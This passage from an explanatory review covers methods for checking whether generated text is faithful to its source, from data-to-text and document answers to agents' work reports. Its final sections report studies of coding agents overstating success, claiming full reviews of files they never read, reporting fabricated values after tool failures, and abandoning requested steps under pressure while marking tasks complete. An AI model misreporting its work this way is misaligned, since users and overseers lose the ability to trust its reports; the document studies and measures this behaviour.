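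Extra training can lower error rates considerably. Training Qwen3-32B on WebNLG reduced the share of its hockey reports in which GPT-5.1 found errors from 47% to 2%, and the share of its chart captions from 61% to 22%. Song and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on texts written by Qwen3-32B. The best small versions made errors in 2% of hockey reports and 28% of chart captions, but in 70% of weather forecasts.

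The examples that Song and colleagues print include a hockey game from November 2023 and a forecast from January 2024, and models trained later may have seen such data. Anyone can run Quintd again to collect new data. They did so to get more training inputs, but tested their models on the original inputs. They also suspect that large models already know much of the information about phones.

### Separating reading from remembering

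When a model reports a true fact, it may have read it in the input or remembered it from training. A test can distinguish the two only if the input differs from what the model could have learned.

The GEM 2024 shared task, a competition run by a research initiative on evaluating generated text, therefore gave systems three versions of its inputs. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, illustrate them with a birth year:

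- **Factual:** Barack Obama was born in 1961.
- **Counterfactual:** Lady Gaga was born in 1961. The organisers swapped one real entity for another of the same kind.
- **Fictional:** Wonyer Lator was born in 4397. A language model invented the name and the value.

A faithful system should state each of these as given. If it writes that Lady Gaga was born in 1986, it has replaced its input with something it learned elsewhere. Researchers call the clash between an input and a model's stored knowledge a context–memory conflict.

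Crowd workers in the shared task rated each text from 1 to 7 on whether it contained all the information in its input. SaarLST, the highest-rated English system on this criterion, averaged 5.99 on factual inputs and about 5.84 on the other two versions of the inputs, as calculated from its published averages. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model from the OSU CompLing team had a larger drop, from 4.99 to about 4.60.

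The competition also included a useful control, RDFpyrealb, which uses only handwritten rules and so has no remembered facts to interfere with its input. It scored 5.60 on true inputs and about 5.56 on false ones, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had scored clearly lower on false inputs, the cause would have to be the inputs themselves or the people rating them.

Sedoc and colleagues also had four language models rate the texts. The models usually ranked the systems as people did but gave higher scores. On inputs like those in WebNLG, the models gave SaarLST an average of 6.78 for completeness, while people gave it 5.75.

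### Nine models and 2,847 inputs

Kochelka and colleagues used the three versions to study the conflict in newer models. They started with questions that native speakers had written about Czech and Slovak local knowledge, because models are less likely to have learned such facts. A language model turned each question and answer into triples, and another labelled every subject and object as a person, place, date or other type. The researchers could then make counterfactual inputs by swapping items of the same type, and fictional ones by inserting invented names.

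The dataset contained 1,023 factual inputs and 912 inputs in each of the other two versions, 2,847 in all. Each input had one to nine triples. Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, described every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. The instructions required the models to use only the triples and preserve all values exactly.

Each model also classified every input five times as factual, counterfactual or fictional, and the majority answer counted. This classification matters because a false date can conflict with a model's memory only if the model has some idea of the right one. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, classified 54% of the inputs correctly. The small models classified 33% to 36% correctly, while guessing would give about 33%.

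Kimi K3, the judge for the main results, scored each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5. The left half of the table groups the scores by the true version of the input, and the right half by the model's own classification.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual | Classified as factual | Classified as fictional | Classified as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.92 |
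| Medium (4) | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Small (3) | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.88 | 3.64 | 3.44 |

Across all nine models, counterfactual inputs lowered scores by 0.049 points and fictional ones by 0.030. If every affected text lost exactly one point, a drop of 0.049 would mean about one text in 20 was affected.

The small models' averages are low mostly because the judge gave the lowest score to any text in the wrong language, even if its facts were right. These models scored 4.70 in English but 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, while the large models scored 4.97 and 4.85, respectively.

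Whether a model classified an input as factual or counterfactual made little difference to its score, except among the small models, which together scored 0.44 points lower on inputs they classified as counterfactual. This gap is hard to interpret because two of the three small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Tiny Aya, individually scored higher on those inputs. Their classifications were also close to guesswork, and a label given in answer to a prompt may not amount to a belief.

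Using local facts makes leakage less likely, but it also means that the models often had no strong memory for the input to contradict. The penalty may not be as small for facts that every model has memorized.

### How another judge would have changed the result

Kochelka and colleagues had tuned their scoring prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored the same texts. Counterfactual inputs lowered its scores by 0.177 points, more than three times the drop in Kimi's scores.

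The judges' error labels differed even more. The next table shows how often each judge found unsupported information in the two large models' texts, grouped by how the models classified the inputs.

| Judge | Classified as factual | Classified as fictional | Classified as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Results from DeepSeek alone would suggest that large models invent information three times as often when they take their input to be false, but the difference disappears with Kimi. The researchers warn that these labels are less stable than the scores.

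DeepSeek had looked acceptable overall, with 80.9% of its scores within one point of the human score on the 540 texts used to tune the prompt. The other judges in the study reached 87.6% to 89.4%. The clearest warning sign was that DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.35 on the held-out texts.

Even a high kappa can hide a bias that favours one version of the input, so a researcher has to compare the judge with people separately for each version. Leniency here means the judge's average score minus the human average for the same texts:

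measured gap = real gap + (leniency on factual texts − leniency on counterfactual texts)

Kimi scored factual texts 0.35 points higher than people did, fictional texts 0.25 higher and counterfactual texts 0.16 higher. It therefore overscored factual texts by 0.19 points more than counterfactual ones, almost four times the gap of 0.049 that it measured. We can't simply subtract this difference and conclude that the models are slightly more faithful to counterfactual inputs, because the 648 texts scored by people were chosen to include more low scores than usual. But the real gap could plausibly be zero, and Kochelka and colleagues say that they cannot cleanly separate it from the judge's bias.

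Telling the judges which version each text came from raised DeepSeek's scores by 0.148 points on average and by 0.25 on counterfactual texts, but reduced its agreement with people. Kimi's scores changed by no more than they might have in a repeat run.

Disbelief does not clearly explain the bias either. DeepSeek misclassified 45% of the counterfactual texts as factual, and Kimi misclassified 44% of the factual texts as counterfactual. DeepSeek scored the texts it classified as counterfactual only 0.10 points lower than those it classified as factual, a difference that could be due to chance. Kimi's scores for its two groups differed by 0.33 points, but people's scores for the same texts differed by more, 0.57 points.

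### When a model corrects its input

In a few texts, a model did replace its input with what it had learned. One counterfactual input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because the date was before his birth. Another input gave Austria's short name as "PIENAP", but Tiny Aya wrote "Austria".

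These statements are errors under the in-the-data standard, but a reader who checked the date of the battle or Austria's official name in an encyclopedia would find them correct. The same behaviour could cause harm when the data are right and what the model learned in training is out of date. For example, if a company's records list a new director, a model might write the old director's name instead, and the sentence would look plausible.

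A stronger instruction did not solve the problem. Kochelka and colleagues warned the models that some inputs would contradict common knowledge and told them to express every triple as given, without correcting it. The average score changed by only −0.012, and nearly half the texts were identical to those written without the instruction.

Models also seem to recognise some false inputs without departing from them. When DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote texts instead of judging them, it classified 49% of the inputs correctly, better than several models in the study, but its faithfulness, as scored by Kimi, varied by only 0.03 points across the three versions.

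### Long tables, calculation and selection

The inputs in this study had at most nine triples, and the models had to express all of them without inferring anything. A score of 4.9 out of 5 on this task is weak evidence of how accurately a model would write a report that requires it to search a long table, calculate or choose what to mention.

With longer inputs, a model can copy a number exactly but attach it to the wrong day, as in a forecast that Song and colleagues print from their best small model for weather. The data for the town of Goulding list conditions every six hours. The forecast gives 7.77°C with moderate rain for 3 January, then 7.46°C with overcast clouds for "the following day". But the second pair of values matches the record for 18:00 on 3 January, and the early readings for 4 January were 5.18°C and 3.52°C.

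Models can also make errors when they calculate from the data. Eida and colleagues had models write statements with words such as "all" and "most" about tables of 15 rows. Between 96% and 100% of the statements referred only to things in the table, but many were false. The researchers judged 56% of Llama 3.1 8B's statements true, 75% of Llama 3.1 70B's, 92% of GPT-OSS 20B's and 96.5% of GPT-OSS 120B's.

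GPT-OSS 120B is the model that had the highest average faithfulness, 4.96, in the study by Kochelka and colleagues. With 20 statements per table and an error rate of 3.5% per statement, about half of the lists would contain at least one false statement if errors were independent (1 − 0.965²⁰ ≈ 0.51). The models also chose what to state, so they could avoid difficult calculations that a user's question might require.

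Selection is harder to score, because a model can reduce its errors by leaving out content. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate how much of the important content each text covered. For the best large open model on each subject, the estimate was 92% for Wikidata facts, 78% for hockey, 76% for phones, 61% for charts and 46% for weather. The subjects with the longest inputs had the lowest coverage, and weather also had the most errors.

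The same researchers trained a version of Qwen3-32B on the E2E restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG. GPT-5.1 found no errors in that version's 100 hockey reports, but rated their coverage at 2.56 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the version trained on WebNLG.

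## Which methods carry over to answers based on documents?

People also ask language models to answer questions from documents, such as contracts, news articles or web pages. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about ultrasound scans in pregnancy. The source passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 for good 3D pictures and adds that the best ones come between weeks 24 and 30. One model's answer recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". A table would list the two periods as separate records, but the passage puts them in one sentence, so a checker has to separate the claims before it can detect that the model attached the wrong period to "best".

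Omissions are also harder to define, because nobody has listed the facts that an answer needs. The same passage warns that a scan before week 17 may get the baby's sex wrong, "leading to an extra coat of paint for your bedroom". A good answer would probably include the warning and leave out the remark about paint.

The methods for structured data depend on such a list to different degrees.

| Method | With a document as the source |
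|---|---|
| Slot error rate | Fails, because a document has no fixed set of slots |
| BLEU and ROUGE | Work as before, with the same weaknesses, if someone has written a reference answer |
| PARENT | Loses its recall against the table, which needs separate records |
| Extracting facts and looking them up | Becomes splitting the answer into claims and looking for support in the text |
| Running a program on the data | Works only for tables inside the document |
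| Entailment models | Carry over easily, since both sides are already text and need no templates |
| Questions about the text and its source | Carry over, since question-answering models began with text |
| Span annotation | Carries over, though annotators have more to read |

### Attribution to a source

The in-the-data standard has a close counterpart for documents. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement as attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to [source], [statement]", even if the source is wrong.

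In one example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. A listener can work out from these dates that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, so a statement saying this passes. If a chatbot answers only "he was 25 years old", the annotator can't apply the test without knowing who "he" is and which moment the chatbot means, so they first have to complete the sentence from the conversation.

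Annotators first read a text without its source and decide whether they understand all of it. They then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the text. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, since annotators might otherwise use it to fill gaps in an unclear text.

Annotators fail the whole text if a single detail is unsupported. This rule is strict, but it lets them reject a summary whose sentences mislead together even though each is supported, such as the report in which Isaiah Thomas "added" points for the other team.

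Rashkin and colleagues tried the test on ToTTo tables, news summaries and two sets of conversations. Agreement between annotators was about as high for ToTTo (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74) as for the conversations (0.76 and 0.79), and lowest for the summaries (0.69). By the end of the study, annotators averaged 73 seconds for a conversational answer, 194 for a table description and 264 for a summary. The amount of text therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the source is a table or a document.

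Many human-written references failed the test. Among those that annotators could understand, 91% passed for ToTTo and 88% for one set of conversations, but only 54% passed for news summaries and 16% for a second set of conversations, about Wikipedia topics. Comparing an answer with a human-written one can therefore be as misleading for documents as it is for Wikipedia's fact boxes.

### Splitting an answer into claims

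A pass-or-fail verdict gives an answer with one wrong detail the same score as an answer that is wrong throughout. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that an average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split each text into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculate

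FActScore = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

This measure is content precision, calculated on claims instead of records. The researchers average it over all of a model's answers, excluding refusals.

FActScore tested its measure on biographies of 183 people, using Wikipedia as the source. Human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, at 71.5%. These systems are now old. The first two wrote from memory, so their scores measure how well they matched Wikipedia, not how faithfully they reported a document they were given. The same calculation can be used to measure either.

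The score depends on how the text is split into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates good and bad splits with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Suppose the source describes him only as an English mathematician and philosopher.

| Claims after splitting | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
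| He was a mathematician. | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| He was a mathematician. He was a philosopher. He was a food critic. He was French. | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The same four claims, plus two that the splitter invented: he was an engineer, and he was a dancer. | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| He was a French mathematician. He was a philosopher and food critic. | 0 of 2 | 0% |

Only the second row fully reflects the sentence. The first leaves out the sentence's errors, the third counts the splitter's mistakes as the writer's, and in the fourth, each error makes a correct claim count as wrong.

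Wanner and colleagues compared methods of splitting text into claims, using 6,000 biographies written by 12 language models. Depending on the method, a biography yielded between 20 and 44 claims on average, and the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of that range came from one method based on grammatical analysis, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil". GPT-4 scored lower than ChatGPT with this method, but higher with every method that simply prompted a language model with each sentence. The researchers recommend first checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding those that the sentence does not support.

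Splitting a claim into atomic facts can also remove words that the claim depends on. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a procedure that checks each fact a second time with the full claim as context.

Missing information causes the same difficulty here as it did with the Nokia's list of colours. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's films. Her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. Min and colleagues class this as a contradiction because Wikipedia should have mentioned the role if it were real, but that inference depends on how complete Wikipedia's coverage is.

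Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions. They report errors below two percentage points, but no single version achieved this for all three systems. One that used a Llama model came within 1.4 points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but gave PerplexityAI 61.6% instead of 71.5%. A version that used ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately but often produced a less accurate overall score, because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, so its errors did not cancel out.

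### One annotation scheme for tables and documents

Niu and colleagues used the same span annotation for three tasks, which makes their collection, RAGTruth, useful for comparing data-to-text generation with document-based answers. Six language models answered everyday questions from three web passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured records and customer reviews. Two annotators marked each of the 17,790 responses, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. The two agreed on whether a response contained an error in 91.8% of cases, and on the marked words in 78.8%.

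Niu and colleagues' categories separate conflicts with the source from "baseless" information, and evident errors from subtle ones. Of two extra labels, one marks additions that may be true, such as the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, and the other marks cases where the model took an empty field to mean "no". Niu and colleagues count both as errors, but other evaluators can exclude them.

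The next table gives results for two models from 2023, each used to detect whether an answer contained any error. One was GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt, and the other was Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on RAGTruth.

| Task | Answers with errors, all models | Answers with errors, GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo, precision / recall | Fine-tuned Llama, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
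| Questions | 29.1% | 4.9% | 33.2% / 90.6% | 61.6% / 76.3% |
| Summaries | 29.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% / 97.6% | 64.0% / 54.9% |
| Data-to-text | 68.6% | 28.1% | 64.3% / 100% | 85.4% / 91.0% |

The models made errors in data-to-text answers more than twice as often as in other answers. But the data-to-text answers were also longer, the models had to write an open-ended overview, and the rule about empty fields added errors, so the difference does not prove that tables are harder to report than documents.

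GPT-4 Turbo also seems to detect errors best in data-to-text answers, but flagging every answer would have given nearly the same result, with 100% recall and a precision of about 69%, the share of answers that contain errors. When it had to find the wrong words, its precision on data-to-text fell to 17.9%. The fine-tuned Llama was better at this, with an F1 of 53.5% on data-to-text, 58.2% on questions and 38.8% on summaries. Both detectors found evident errors more easily than subtle ones.

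Niu and colleagues used the fine-tuned detector to choose between two models' answers to the same prompt. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choosing the answer with fewer flagged passages reduced the share of answers with errors from 9.8% to 5.6%. A detector can therefore be useful for choosing between answers even if it makes many mistakes.

### Newer detectors and old answers

Researchers have since proposed many other detectors, including MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which aims to check answers against documents efficiently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) concludes that no single approach works in every situation. For example, trained detectors need well-annotated data, while detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

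Tests of newer detectors often reuse RAGTruth. *LUMINA* (2025) uses RAGTruth's answers from Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with a later set from Llama 3 8B. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests its detector on RAGTruth and on answers to questions about Wikipedia articles and car manuals. The paper scores only whole answers, so the results don't show whether the detector identified which words were wrong.

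Reusing the answers makes detectors easy to compare, but it gives little evidence of how well they work on current models, whose remaining errors may be harder to find.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding tests newer models on longer documents. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the benchmark's second version in December, with results for 15 models. The prompts are the same as in the first version, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports 1,719 of them, half public and half private. Keeping some prompts private makes leakage less likely.

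In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. One request is for a federal court's conclusion about medical marijuana, and another is for a summary of a study of pregnancies after 40. The test excludes requests that need creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge, so it barely tests the calculations that cause many errors in reports on tables.

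Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every answer. As in the attribution test, an answer fails if any of its claims is unsupported. The judges also fail answers that avoid the request. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the financial report but gives no reason.

Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 other answers. Their percentages imply that people rated 252 of them grounded (fully supported) and 68 ungrounded.

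| Judge | Ungrounded answers found | Answers flagged | Detection recall | Detection precision | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 75 | 49% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 115 | 68% | 40% | 72% |

A judge that accepted every answer would have matched human judgments 79% of the time, more often than either of these, but would have found no errors. To avoid rewarding such a judge, Cheng and colleagues chose among judges by the average of two F1 scores, one for grounded answers and one for ungrounded ones.

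More than half of each judge's flags were false alarms. Together the judges would have given these answers an average score of 70%, while people accepted 79% of them. The published scores may therefore be too low, and the error could differ in size between models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in December 2025, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. Most margins of error were about two points. An early top score on the first version was 83.6%, but that version used other judges, so the lower scores don't mean that models became less faithful. The new version's judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, ranked second and third. Cheng and colleagues used two judges because models tend to favour their own answers, but averaging their scores can reduce that bias, not remove it.

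The same suite tests how well models answer questions from memory, and those scores often diverge from their grounding scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory but 36.2% on grounding, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 62.1% on grounding. General knowledge tests are therefore a poor substitute for measuring faithfulness.

### Rewarding answers that leave things out

Like content precision for tables, FActScore rewards a model for saying little, so Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals. Alpaca and Vicuna had similar precision at the same size in their tests, but the larger version of Vicuna wrote 51 facts per biography and Alpaca only 17.

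The number of facts still does not show whether an answer includes the right ones. In another of their examples, a biography of Mary I of England is accurate but never explains how she regained her place in the line of succession, which she had lost when her parents' marriage was annulled. FACTS Grounding would fail an answer that evades the question, but it has no separate score for a useful answer with an important gap.

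Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure the gap directly. Their program retrieves documents on the subject, extracts a list of facts and removes duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, which means how central it is to the topic. The program converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and, in the main version, adds the two:

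importance = (relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

weighted recall = importance of the covered facts / importance of all the facts

With invented ratings, three facts about Mary I might look like this:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was Queen of England and Ireland from 1553. | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She regained her place in the line of succession. | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
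| Edward VI succeeded Henry VIII in 1547. | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |

The biography includes the first and third facts, so its ordinary recall is 67% and its weighted recall is 2.75/4.50, or 61%. If it had left out Edward instead, ordinary recall would be the same but weighted recall would rise to 83%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and two sets of broader questions, and conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results support this for biographies and one set of questions, but on the other set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o mini, for instance, had 42.6% recall and 38.6% precision. Models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list.

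No model's biographies had a precision above 14.1%, far below the FActScores of 2023, but the absolute figures call for caution. The program counts a claim as unsupported if the retrieved documents lack it, so incomplete retrieval can make a true claim look invented. Jafari and colleagues warn that missing evidence also distorts recall, and that errors at any stage can affect the final score. When the user supplies the document, retrieval is no longer a problem, but a model still selects which facts matter.

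People can instead decide which facts an answer must include. For the image questions in the FACTS suite, annotators listed the essential facts for each answer, and a judge scored coverage and contradictions separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, while GPT-5 scored 59.9% and 64.7%. A single score would have hidden that Gemini did better on coverage and GPT-5 did better on avoiding contradictions. Such lists take work to write, but they would suit document questions equally well.

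### Lessons followed and neglected

All of these methods distinguish in some way between whether the documents support an answer and whether the answer is true, but they differ in how many other practices they adopt from data-to-text research.

| Practice | Attribution test | FActScore | RAGTruth | FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locates the error | No, judges the whole text | Yes, by claim | Yes, by word | No, judges the whole answer |
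| Separates contradicted from unsupported statements | No | No | Yes | No |
| Penalises omissions | No | No | No | Only if the answer fails to address the request |
| Compares automatic judgements with people's | People do all the judging | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Few of these methods measure how much harm an error does. FActScore and its open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), give every fact the same weight. RAGTruth distinguishes evident errors from subtle ones, but this doesn't measure harm either. In a summary of a medical leaflet, a subtle change to a dose can be more dangerous than an obvious mistake about the publisher.

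The human checks are also too small or too general to support some of the comparisons people make with the scores. Because the check of the FACTS judges included only 68 ungrounded answers, each judge's recall has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues report each judge's error rates overall, but not separately for each model on the leaderboard.

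## Can an agent's report be checked against the record of what it did?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as a file editor, a test runner or a database. A program stores each call and its result in an action log, which provides a ready-made list of facts that a document lacks. When the agent finishes, it writes a report for the user.

An agent's report resembles data-to-text output. Tool calls, returned values, test results and file changes are records, and most fit the same pattern of entity, attribute and value as the Copper Kettle's price range. The report selects a few of these records and describes them in prose, as a sportswriter does with the statistics of a game. Unlike a fan who can watch the game, a developer who hands over a task may read only the report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful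 Work Reports by Coding Agents*, add that other agents may rely on the report when they resume the work.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent changes the code of a shop's website and reports: "I edited two files and ran all 48 tests, which passed. The change is live, and the maintainer has approved it." The table compares this report with the log.

| Unit | Log | Report | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
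| Files edited | 2 | 2 | Correct |
| Tests run | 48 | 48 | Correct |
| Tests passed | 45 | 48 | Incorrect |
| Deployment | Not run | Live | Incorrect |
| Style warnings | 7 | Not mentioned | Omitted |
| Maintainer's approval | No entry | Given | Extra |

Using the formulas from Efimov-Zhang and colleagues, the report's content precision is 2 / (2 + 2 + 1), or 0.4, because two of the five things it states are correct. Its content recall is also 2 / (2 + 2 + 1), or 0.4, because it correctly gives two of the log's five entries.

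A second report might read: "I edited three files and ran 48 tests, of which 45 passed. There are eight style warnings. The new code follows the team's naming rules." It gets the files and warnings wrong, leaves out the deployment and adds a claim about naming, so it also scores 0.4 on both measures. But its reader learns that three tests failed, while the first report's reader believes that a tested and approved change is already running.

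Weights can separate the two, for example by counting the number of tests passed, the deployment and the approval each five times as much as any other unit.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Content precision, unweighted | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Content precision, weighted | 2/17 = 0.12 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Content recall, unweighted | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Content recall, weighted | 2/13 = 0.15 | 6/13 = 0.46 |

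The factor of five is arbitrary, and an evaluator should fix the weights before scoring any reports. Yang and colleagues similarly advise people who review agents' work to concentrate on the claims that determine what they accept, merge or deploy.

As with a match report, an evaluator can measure recall only after deciding what the report should have included. For an agent's report, the user's request determines part of this. In a case from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour under pressure, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add and remove items in Spotify. The agent made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. A checker that compared the reported additions with the log would find no error in them. To detect the omission, it must also compare the report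 with the request.

### Reviews that skipped files

In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to take actions it never took. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company said it had reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

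*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) recounts this history and tests 12 newer models. The researchers gave each model five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and asked it to report how it had scoped the review. The files for each task fit within every model's context window, so lack of space could not explain a skipped file.

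A program used the log to work out which files each agent had read. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Runs | Left a file unread | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
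| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |

Across all 12 models, agents left a file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs the report was misleading, either because it claimed a full review or because it did not mention the gap. An evaluator has to count both. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, so checking only the claims would have given it a high rating, but most of its incomplete reviews gave no indication that they were incomplete. Gemini's figures are not comparable with the others, because it refused the three tasks that involved code and the two remaining tasks had the most text to read.

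Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but they had warned their users.

The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after OpenAI's training work on o3 but were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so the training had not solved the problem for this kind of task. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people about easier work.

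### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied ordinary use through SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents on public software projects. One researcher labeled 435 reports by comparing them with the logs that preceded them, and another verified the labels. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more. The developers had chosen to have their sessions recorded, so they may not be typical.

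The researchers also collected 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, to find out what kinds of mistake agents make. A claim could belong to more than one category of mistake.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the agent had sent the work to the wrong branch of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when there were ten |
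| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A possible cause of missing sound presented as the established one |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | A healthy status that belonged to an older version |

Users had noticed all of these mistakes, so the sample probably contains too few that are hard to notice. Users sent a median of three further messages to deal with a mistake.

The researchers also used the categories as a checklist for FaithDetector, an automatic detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with its log. They tested it on 2,356 claims and compared it with the same model given only a request to find unfaithful claims. The percentages they report imply the following counts.

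| Method | Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | False alarms | Detection recall | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simple request | 289 | 78 | 60% | 79% |
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 87% | 91% |

These figures are high compared with those for judges of document-based answers, but the test left out every claim that could not be shown true or false from the log. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector.

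Claims of completion deserve the most suspicion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, also compares final reports with logs and finished files. Nine reports conflicted with these records, and in all nine the agent claimed the work was complete. There were no conflicts in the 21 reports where the agent admitted partial completion or failure.

### When a tool returns nothing useful

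Agents sometimes report success after a tool returns a failure or a partial result, which *HINTBench* (2026) calls a "state false report". In one of its examples, an agent uploads three of five files and reports that it uploaded all five. *AgentDecept* describes a more extreme case, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota during a Gmail cleanup, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

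Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what makes such reports more likely. They had a model ask a tool for a value, such as a bank balance, and made the tool return an unusable result every time. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old. In 14.1% of 688 cases, it either presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not answering, such as that it could not access account balances. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers and agreed with human labels 94% of the time, but on a sample of only 30 items.

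Whether the model gave a false report depended mostly on whether the tool's status showed the failure. The model never gave a false report under the main prompt when the tool returned an error status, but it gave one in 45% of cases when the status was "ok" and the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

A comparison with the log would miss some of these errors. If the tool returns the corrupted balance "#Zx!!" and the model writes "The current balance is #Zx!!", the sentence matches the record exactly, but Sethi and colleagues count it as a fabrication because it presents an unusable value as the answer. A checker therefore has to check that the record contains usable data before comparing the report with it.

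### Developers' own measurements

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. The system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI now cover false reports, but the two companies measure them differently.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, uses an automated audit of behaviour. The audit found the model less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task.

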